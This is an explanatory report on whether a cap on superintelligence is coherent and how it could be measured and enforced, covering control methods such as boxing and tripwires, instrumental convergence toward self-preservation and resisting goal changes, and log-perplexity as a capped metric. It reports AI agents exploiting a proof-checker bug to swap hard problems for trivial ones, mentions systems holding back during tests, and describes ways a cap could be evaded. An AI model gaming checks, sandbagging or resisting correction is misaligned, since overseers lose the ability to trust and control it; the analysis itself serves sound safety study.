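# Capping a Superintelligence: Whether the Idea Is Coherent and What Could Hold the Limit in Place

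## What it means to cap a superintelligence

A cap on superintelligence is a limit on how capable or powerful the strongest AI systems may become. The limit is above human level but below what developers could otherwise build. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals that people meant it to pursue. The familiar worry is about powerful systems that are not aligned, but Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, people would still have to decide how powerful a system should be, even if they got its goals right.

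NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced a post in which Altman called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. That seems fair, since someone still has to work out exactly what the limit applies to and what would keep it in place against competitors, better algorithms and possibly the AI system itself.

### Superintelligence, capability and power

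In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard meaning, an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every field, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify because it excels in only one field. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things that no individual could, but Bostrom pointed out that they are worse than one person at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation. For AI, a superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. This is tolerable as a definition, but it would be awkward to use as a rule because "greatly" and "nearly all" have no numbers attached.

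In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished several forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Because the baseline is an ordinary mind, as Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* notes, such a system might never have a thought that a person could not reach given enough time. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on problems that split into parts. Corporations are the closest existing example, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, somewhat as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot.

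These forms perform differently even on simple jobs. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner. Ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. It is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the *quality* of a mind by ten. A limit on thinking speed would therefore leave the quality of the thinking unchanged. Bostrom also held that each form could eventually produce the others, so they differ mainly in what each can do directly.

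The rest of this report also relies on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and testers measure it by performance on tasks. Power is how much a system can change in the world, which depends on its resources and access as well as its capability. A heart surgeon stranded on a small island is as skilled as she was in her hospital, but she can save very few people without an operating theatre, a blood bank and a team. Similarly, an AI model could have the same capability on any given task whether it runs on a sealed computer with a single user or in a thousand copies with network access and money to spend, but it would have much more power in the second setting.

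The phrase "when it tries" also does some work. If a system holds back during a test, the score understates its capability.

A cap could limit either capability or power, and OpenAI's wording mixes the two. OpenAI proposes limiting how smart systems are, which is capability, but the harm it fears is a loss of human control, which also depends on power.

### The four parts of a cap

A proposal for a cap in the full sense must specify the quantity it limits, the level of the limit, the systems it covers, and who or what enforces it. For example, a law could forbid the public sale of any AI system that scores more than twice as high as the best human team on a fixed set of research problems, and require a national regulator to test every system before release.

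Now alter one part at a time.

- **Quantity.** Let the law limit the number of computer operations that go into training a system, in place of its test score. A developer with a better algorithm could then stay under the operation count and produce a system that scores far above the old line.
- **Level.** Lower the limit from twice the best human team to the team's own score. On these problems the law now forbids superhuman performance altogether. Or keep the factor of two, but measure it against whatever human teams can do each year, so that the ceiling rises as people improve.
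- **Systems.** Extend the law from products on sale to everything a developer runs. The original version would have let a company keep a much stronger system for its own research, including research on how to build the next one.
- **Enforcer.** Replace the regulator with the developer's own safety team, with a treaty between states, or with the system's own goals, if engineers could build one that keeps itself under the limit.

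Each change produces a different proposal that can fail in its own way, and an objection to one may not apply to another. People can easily miss these differences when they argue for or against "limits" in general. OpenAI's statement, for instance, partly specifies the quantity to limit, but not the level of the limit or an enforcer.

### A cap, a ban, a pause and a slower pace

Several other restrictions sound like a cap but work differently. Let $C(t)$ be the capability of the strongest existing system at time $t$, on an agreed scale. A cap requires $C(t) \le L$ at all times, for some level $L$. A limit on pace requires that $C$ grow no faster than some rate $r$. A pause holds $C$ constant for a while and then lets it grow again. A ban rules out a kind of system or a method of building one, regardless of how fast $C$ grows and often regardless of its level.

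Suppose the strongest AI system scores 100 on some scale of capability, and a pace limit allows an increase of 5 points a month. Developers could lawfully reach 160 after a year, and any score given enough time. A cap of 160 with no pace limit would let them reach 160 tomorrow but go no higher. A pace limit gives people time to study each generation of systems and adapt to it, while a cap makes sense if you think that beyond a certain point extra time would not be enough.

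*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI systems that improve AI, lists several of these options together: speed limits on the capability gained per month, enforced pauses when systems reach particular levels, and bans on certain approaches. Its examples do not include a lasting ceiling, and companies had not tried one by late 2026, though some had paused training. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, asking that AI development slow down.

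The categories overlap once the level can move. If $L$ rises on a fixed calendar, the cap is a pace limit applied in steps. If $L$ rises only when developers have shown that their safeguards work, the cap is a series of pauses of unknown length. OpenAI's proposal looks most like the second kind, because its limits "can evolve" and progress past each threshold would require evidence of sufficient safeguards. It would also be a cap in the stronger sense if society chose to stay at some level, a decision that Altman explicitly left to society.

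### From an intelligence explosion to methods of control

The argument for worrying about machine intelligence without a limit goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

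Quotations of Good sometimes omit that proviso. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of passages from Good onwards, ends his sentence just before it. The proviso is the interesting part for a cap because Good saw that control was a separate condition, and he expected the method of control to come from the machine. His argument also contains no stopping point, so a cap would have to supply one.

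Good's process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human involvement. In an account for Edge, an online magazine, Bostrom described a "seed AI" that creates a smarter version of itself, which uses its greater intelligence to improve itself further, with each cycle faster than the last. A successor system is any AI that an AI builds, trains or modifies, whether it is a separate program or a changed version of the original.

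People use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, and the difference would matter in a law. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom Cunningham quotes, reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole range of automation, including cases where humans still do almost all the work. A ban using the broader definition could cover a lot of ordinary engineering, since the paper's minor examples of partial automation include an AI-designed method of multiplying matrices from 2022.

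Nor does recursive self-improvement have to end in an explosion. A common model makes the growth of capability $A$ depend on its present level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

Here $k$ is a positive constant and $r$ measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Growth is exponential at $r = 1$ and slower than exponential below 1. Above 1, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, so in practice something the model omits must limit growth before then. The loop could produce an intelligence explosion, but the gains could also fizzle out.

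By 2014 Bostrom had sorted the ways of keeping such a system in check into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it aims at. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) tabulates the methods of both kinds, and *Superintelligence 13*, another guide from the reading group, describes the capability control methods in more detail.

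| Family | Method | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Restrict the system's contact with the outside world |
| Capability control | Incentives | Arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays, for example through rewards that people control |
| Capability control | Stunting | Run it on inferior hardware, or give it poor or limited information |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Test it without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a boundary |
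| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Program ethical rules into it |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Teach it to act within narrow constraints |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for selecting its moral rules |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start from a benign system, such as a human brain, and add AI to it |

Of the methods in the table, stunting is the closest to a cap on capability. Boxing mostly limits power, since it removes access but leaves skill intact, like the surgeon's island. Tripwires could be part of an enforcer. Domesticity belongs to a different approach, in which the system stays within bounds because of its goals.

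*Superintelligence 13* raises two doubts about the capability methods. It may be hard to limit a system enough to make it safe while keeping it useful, and a restrained system can be overtaken by an unrestrained one as soon as somebody else is less careful. Better engineering of the restrained system would not solve the second problem, because that problem depends on which systems the cap covers. The guide also allows that this may be too pessimistic, since a restrained AI might still be very useful, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

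### Goals, expected utility and instrumental convergence

Arguments about whether a limit would hold often depend on what an AI system would be trying to do. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an intermediate, or instrumental, goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final one. If a woman wants to see her grandson, buying a train ticket is an intermediate goal, and she drops it if he turns up at the door. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophical commentary on Bostrom's book, says that an agent tailors everything else it does to its final goals. Saying that an AI system has goals in this sense describes what its choices tend to bring about and doesn't imply that it has feelings about them.

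Expected utility is the usual way to make "pursuing a goal" precise under uncertainty. A utility function $U$ gives each possible outcome $o$ a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

An expected-utility maximiser weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. For example, a delivery system might value an on-time parcel at 10 and a late one at 0. The free road gets the parcel there on time with probability 0.9, for an expected utility of 9. The toll road raises the probability to 0.99 but costs 2 whether or not the parcel is on time, for an expected utility of 7.9, so the system takes the free road. If an on-time parcel is worth 100 instead,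 the totals are 90 and 97, and the system takes the toll road, even though its beliefs about the roads have not changed. When enough is at stake, a maximiser will give up other things it values for a small gain in certainty.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named five candidates. An agent has a reason to preserve itself because it can then keep working toward its goal. It has a reason to resist changes to its final goals because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. It also has reasons to become more intelligent, which leads to better decisions, to improve its technology, which gets more out of the same inputs, and to acquire resources such as energy and computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. None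 of this requires the agent to value survival or wealth for their own sake.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom thought "drives" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that people file their tax returns because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of most of what they want, not because they have a drive to file.

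The claim is about what is likely across many goals and situations, and it has exceptions. The intermediate goal that matters most for a cap is greater intelligence, since an agent pursuing it has a reason to push against the limit. Bostrom thought this reason would be very strong for an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. It would be weaker where thinking takes a lot of resources or where others can provide good advice. His example of the weak case is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

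## Whether a capped superintelligence is a coherent idea

An AI system's reasons to resist a limit matter only if the limit has a definite meaning. Some critics doubt that a limit on a superintelligence can have one, either because they consider a superintelligence unlimited by definition or because they think the word "superintelligence" has no clear meaning.

### The charge of contradiction

If "superintelligence" means something with no upper limit, a capped superintelligence is a contradiction. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) noted that people often take a superintelligence's power to be practically unbounded. They used the word instead for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics. A system held below a cap would not count as a superintelligence in that sense either.

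The usual definitions require much less. Bostrom's, for instance, sets only a minimum. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, also sets a minimum, though a high one. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

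Write $F$ for the minimum and $L$ for the cap. A capped superintelligence is then any system whose capability $C$ satisfies

$$F \le C \le L$$

A capped superintelligence is a contradiction only if the cap, $L$, is below $F$, the minimum capability that counts as superintelligence. A highway authority can define a heavy lorry as one over 12 tonnes and still keep lorries over 40 tonnes off a bridge.

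Heninger and Johnson had good reason to use their more extreme definition. Any limit on a mind of arbitrarily high ability also limits every lesser mind, so they could look for limits that no amount of intelligence would remove.

### Limits from physics and from chaos

There are several such limits. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, which restricts how fast information travels, Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy. Another is Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

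$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a data centre drawing one gigawatt could erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ bits a second, far more than current chips achieve. Every system that anyone could build therefore has some bound, so a capped superintelligence is not a contradiction, but the physical limit helps little in choosing where to set the cap.

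Other limits apply sooner. An experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's biology, unless someone can simulate it precisely enough, and moving matter takes time and energy however clever the planner is. Mathematical limits can matter little in practice. Programs play chess extremely well by approximation, even though no computer will play provably perfect chess because the tree of possible games is too large to search. Genewein and colleagues conclude that no one can predict from the known limits whether an ASI could, for instance, cure ageing.

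Heninger and Johnson get a sharper result for prediction. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting conditions with error $\delta_0$, the error grows at rate $\lambda$, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\Delta$. The forecast then lasts for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Because of the logarithm, better measurement brings rapidly shrinking returns. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days to the forecast, and another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more. The forecaster also cannot reduce $\delta_0$ to zero, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Weather simulations, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local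 historical climate.

Heninger and Johnson accept that intelligence can still help with chaotic systems. A forecaster can often predict a chaotic system's statistics even when its exact path is unpredictable, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. They also think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. That would be an important limit on a superintelligence's power, but they present it as an open question.

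Tasks vary a lot in how much room there is to improve on human performance. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so there is nothing left to cap. In long-range weather forecasting, a limit of "ten times the human forecast" might have no effect, because forecasts could reach the limit of what is predictable first. A cap set at the same multiple of human ability for every task would therefore restrict performance on some tasks without affecting others.

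### One number or many abilities

The writer Kevin Kelly argued on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If he is right, a limit cannot be defined by how much smarter than people an AI is, because there is no such quantity.

One possible answer is to construct the missing quantity. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the contributors to *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a universal measure of intelligence in 2007. It is the average performance of an agent over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

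$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable tasks, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward on task $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

Even in the most general theory available, intelligence has a maximum. No agent can score higher on the Legg-Hutter measure than AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, revises the probabilities as it observes more, and plans for the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approximate it from below.

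The measure would be unworkable as a legal standard because nobody can compute the score. The weights also depend on which reference computer is used to write the programs, and most of the tasks are of no interest to anyone. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only to make the idea of a continuum precise. They mention restricting it to tasks of current and future human interest, but somebody would then have to choose those tasks. Legg and Hutter do show that intelligence can have many dimensions and still be measured by a single number, though that number depends on weights that people can disagree about.

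The disagreement matters because AI systems have uneven abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligence and "savant" AI, which is superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere. In an invented example, three systems are scored on a scale where the best human expert gets 100 on each ability. One regulator caps a system's average score at 140, and another caps its highest score at 200.

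| System | Mathematics | Biology | Persuasion | Programming | Average | Highest | Average capped at 140 | Highest capped at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Savant | 60 | 300 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 300 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Mixed | 110 | 120 | 100 | 190 | 130 | 190 | Allowed | Allowed |

The cap on the average forbids Even, the clearest candidate for a superintelligence, but allows Savant, which is three times as good as the best human biologist on this scale. A regulator worried mainly about engineered disease would therefore have allowed the wrong system. The cap on the highest score forbids Savant and allows Even, so it would do little for someone who mainly fears a system that can outthink people at everything at once.

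Changing the weights changes the verdicts too. Suppose the first regulator gives biology half the weight and splits the rest equally. Savant's average becomes 180, Even's stays at 160 and Mixed's falls to about 127. Savant is now the "smartest" of the three, although none of the systems has changed.

A regulator could also set a separate limit for each ability instead of a single number. This is the most direct answer to Kelly, since a cap only has to separate permitted ability profiles from forbidden ones, not rank all possible minds from stupid to clever. The drawbacks are that somebody must list the abilities, and that any ability missing from the list has no limit.

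Separate levels can also permit more than they appear to. A rule that no system may beat the best human expert at anything would still allow a system that scores exactly 100 on all four abilities, although no person is the world's best mathematician, biologist, persuader and programmer at once. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and above it in none, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

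### Many copies of a capped system

A limit on each system can also fail to limit what the systems do together. Suppose a law holds every AI system to the level of one human expert, and a company runs 10,000 copies of such a system at 50 times human speed. Together they do

$$10{,}000 \times 50 = 500{,}000$$

person-years of work each year. That equals the labour of 50,000 experts over ten years, which is about the size of the group that Genewein and colleagues use to define ASI. They find it hard to argue that human-level systems run in enormous numbers and at enormous speed would fall short of superintelligence, even though no single one of them is superhuman.

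Results do not grow in proportion to labour, though. Suppose a project would take one person 100 years, and that 95 of those years can be split into separate pieces while the other five must happen in order. The copies finish the separable part in under two hours and the rest in about five weeks, which makes them roughly 1,000 times faster than one person, not 500,000 times. If one of the five years is spent waiting for cells to grow, the project takes about 13 months, because thinking faster does not speed up the cells. Identical copies may also share the same blind spots. Human groups benefit from specialisation as well as numbers, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how far a group of near-identical language models could get the same benefit.

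Even with these deductions, the group is far more capable than any person, and it can grow. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that the number of AI workers could increase about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 10,000 copies would become 250,000 after one year and 6.25 million after two, while each copy remained as capable as before.

The same gap would exist if nature imposed the cap. Alexander Lerchner, another contributor to the report, has proposed that systems trained mainly on human writing face an "abstraction barrier" that prevents them from forming fundamentally new concepts. The report illustrates this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. The barrier could hold each system near human level, but the report allows that large groups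 of these systems might still become superintelligent.

The obvious fix is to treat a group of copies as one system. Genewein and colleagues already do this, since a single ASI in their sense may consist of millions of instances. A rule could limit the combined performance of all the copies that one company or customer directs toward a shared task. But the rule would have to define which copies belong to the group. If 10,000 businesses each run one agent, and the agents solve a problem by trading with one another, there may be no shared task and no one directing the group. Courts face a similar difficulty in competition law when they decide whether several firms count as one, and they manage it with imperfect but usable rules. The copies problem shows that a cap "for each system" is incompletely specified, which is a weaker objection than incoherence.

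### Smarter than which people?

Altman wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, that limits relative to people can increase "as human capabilities grow". Human capabilities grow partly because people get better tools, including AI.

Suppose a rule limits an AI's performance $C$ to at most $k$ times human performance $H$, so that $C \le kH$. If people may use the strongest AI when $H$ is measured, they can always do at least as well as the AI by handing it the task. So $H$ is at least $C$, and the rule holds for every $k$ of 1 or more, however powerful the AI becomes. Genewein and colleagues give an extreme case, in which people reach the level of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) on any task by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer.

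A delay does not fix this. Suppose $k = 2$, human performance starts at 1, and people adopt each generation of AI before developers build the next. The cap allows the first system to reach 2. People using it also reach 2, so the cap allows the second system to reach 4, the third 8, and the tenth 1,024. Every system complies with the cap, which now limits only the pace of growth.

Comparing AI with people who have no tools at all would stop the ratchet, but the comparison is less clear than it sounds. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that the disposition to perform tasks successfully belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include other agents, language and technology. A mathematician would perform far worse without her notation, textbooks and colleagues. The "unaided human" is therefore one choice of context, and an odd one. The argument also applies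 to AI, because a model with a search engine and a laboratory may perform very differently from the same model without them.

Fixing the date of the experts' technology works better. Genewein and colleagues imagine experts with the technology of 2010, which they note would not be enough to build an ASI first and let it solve the task. This removes the circularity. Nobody can assemble such a group, so we would have to estimate its performance. If the cap is meant to keep people in control, there is also a deeper drawback, because we could know whether an AI system in 2060 outperforms experts with 2010 technology and still know little about whether the people of 2060 can control it.

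A moving baseline can therefore be reasonable, provided it excludes the capped AI and any tool whose reliability people can check only by trusting that AI. The level would still rise, but only as people established that their other tools worked.

The rule must also specify which people set the baseline. Suppose brain implants make a few hundred people much more capable. A baseline set by the best human would rise with them, even though almost everyone else would understand AI no better than before, whereas one set by the median person would hardly move.

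Genewein and colleagues also consider defining ASI without any human score, as a system that performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. A cap could sit just below that point, so that people always had something to add. This is well defined in principle, but it would track people's usefulness more than their control, since they could contribute meaningfully to a project without understanding its overall direction.

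### The case for limiting power instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence cloud people's reasoning about advanced AI, and propose replacing them with capability and power. They think power is what matters for AI's effects. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing and controlling AI.

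On this view, a government worried about control should limit AI systems' access to things like bank accounts, networks and machinery, and need not settle how intelligent the systems are. History gives the view some support. Human power over nature grew enormously after 1800, and nobody thinks brains improved at a similar rate. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an individual's power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate than on brilliant scheming. It gives the example of Donald Trump, whose position does not come from being the most intelligent person in the world.

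The distinction is more convincing than the charge of incoherence. Kelly's objection and theirs both count against a single unexplained scale of intelligence, but setting a minimum and a maximum on a stated list of tasks does not require such a scale. Power is no easier to measure than intelligence. Money, network access, control of machinery and influence over people are different things, and a regulator who added them up would also have to decide how much weight to give each.

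The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that capability can produce power that nobody granted. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. The designers had not meant to let the agents rewrite the problems, but the agents gained that power through skill at finding flaws.

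This was one bug in one simulation, and a better checker would have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it an ordinary security problem. But any limit on power relies on such barriers, and whether a barrier holds depends partly on how capable the contained system is. A cap on power may therefore require some limit on capability.

### Which versions are well defined

A cap is well defined if someone with complete information about a system could tell whether the system complied with it. Most of the versions above pass this test once their details are filled in.

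| Version of the cap | Well defined? | What it must specify |
|---|---|---|
| "Not too much smarter than people" | No | A quantity, a level and a human baseline |
| Legg-Hutter score | In mathematics, though nobody can compute it | The reference computer, and a substitute that people can calculate |
| Average over a set of tasks | Yes | The tasks, their weights, and the tools and time the AI may use |
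| Separate level for each ability | Yes | The abilities, a level for each, and what happens to abilities not listed |
| Combined performance of a group | Yes, given a boundary | Which copies count together, and over what period |
| Multiple of human performance | Yes, if the baseline excludes the capped AI | Which people, with which tools, at what date |
| Limit on power | Yes, for listed kinds of access | The resources and permissions, and who counts as holding them |

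Whether a system would stay within such a definition after changing itself is a separate question. OpenAI's proposal is incomplete by this test but not contradictory. It names a candidate quantity, log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting text), to use alongside other evaluations. It does not set a level for the cap, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also points out, or specify which people, using which tools, the AI would be compared with.

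## Measuring the quantity to be capped

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested log-perplexity as the quantity to cap in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November 2026. The measure comes from pretraining, when a developer trains a model to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to stay within them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' observation that the proposal leaves open what would count as reaching that point and who would verify it. Log-perplexity is a precise measure, but it isn't obvious what it does and doesn't capture.

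### How log-perplexity works

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, a tester takes a text that the model has not trained on, looks up the probability $p_i$ that it gave to each token that really did come next, and averages the negative logarithms over all $N$ tokens:

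$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds more the lower its probability was. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. They contribute 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the log-perplexity, which is their average, is about 1.03. A lower log-perplexity means that the model predicted the text better.

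Exponentiating the log-perplexity $\ell$ gives the perplexity, $e^{\ell}$. The study notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* describe it as a geometric mean of the inverse probabilities. Its reciprocal, $e^{-\ell}$, is the geometric mean of the probabilities. In the example this is about 36%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%, because the one bad prediction lowers the geometric mean more.

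Converting OpenAI's figures to probabilities requires assuming a base for the logarithm. Log-perplexity is the same as cross-entropy loss, which developers usually compute with natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a geometric-mean probability of about 37%, 0.76 to 47%, and 0.70 to 50%. With base 2, which the study notes use, 0.99 would correspond to 50%.

Pachocki argues that measuring how well a model predicts text can tell us much about its intelligence, because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, and a model must learn a great deal about the world to do either. For example, a programmer might write a comment recording the number a function returns. A model can give that number a high probability only if it has seen the answer before or can work out what the function does.

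### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's scores come from OpenAI's internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, then reported that his company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test set, which OpenAI had let Microsoft use.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Geometric-mean probability | What its developer associates with the score |
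|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | Roughly level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

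The last row is a forecast, not a proposed limit, and PYMNTS notes that Pachocki gave no date for one.

He named four weaknesses of the score himself. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not reflect improvements developers make after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some text is inherently unpredictable.

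The unknown floor affects what a cap would mean. Suppose the unpredictable part of OpenAI's code accounts for 0.60 of the score. A model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 cuts its avoidable error from 0.16 to 0.10, a 38% reduction. If the floor is 0.68, the same change cuts avoidable error from 0.08 to 0.02, a 75% reduction. OpenAI expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. A regulator who set the limit at 0.70 would not know how close it was to the floor.

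Measurement noise also matters more near the floor. OpenAI has acknowledged that its held-out data is small. Suppose the error on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens are independent. A test on 10,000 tokens then has a standard error of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.02$$

which is as wide as the whole window from 0.68 to 0.70. With a million tokens it falls to 0.002. Comparing two models on the same text removes some of the noise, because both find the same passages hard. Still, a legal limit would need a much larger test set than a developer needs for watching its own progress.

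### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 1,000 for each. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and MAI-2 Base, but it comes entirely from the tokenizers.

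Real tokenizers differ enough for this to matter. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to any fixed limit. A single conversion factor would not solve this, because Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that token counts vary significantly with both the model and the kind of text, so a factor that is right for English prose could be wrong for code.

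The usual remedy is to divide the total error by the length of the text in bytes, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. If the text is $B$ bytes long, the score in bits per byte is

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_{i}\ln p_i}{B\ln 2}$$

The $\ln 2$ converts from natural logarithms to bits. If the text above is 4,000 bytes long, both models score 0.36. Suleyman suggested that developers might need this measure for comparisons between companies. He did not need it for his own figure because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer.

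Bits per byte would also make a cap harder to evade. A developer wants a low score to impress customers but a high one to stay under a cap. With a per-token measure, it could raise its score by switching to longer tokens. If a new tokenizer split the same text into 800 tokens, the score would rise to 1.25 bits per token with no loss of ability, while bits per byte would stay at 0.36.

A developer could also evade the cap by leaving the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models score better on a benchmark when its words are common in their training text, which is some evidence that this would work for task scores. Something similar should hold for predicting code. A model trained on less code might be far from the limit on OpenAI's test set and still be very good at biology, for example. If the test covered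 many kinds of text, the developer would have to weaken the model more broadly to evade the cap.

It must also be possible to run every developer's model on the test set, but no developer should be able to train on it or tailor a model to it. OpenAI's permission to Microsoft was a special case, and a lasting standard would probably need a third party to hold the test set and run the models on it.

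### What the score leaves out

After pretraining, developers train the model further, for example by rewarding it for reaching correct answers through written-out reasoning. Pachocki concedes that this kind of reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing the model's perplexity.

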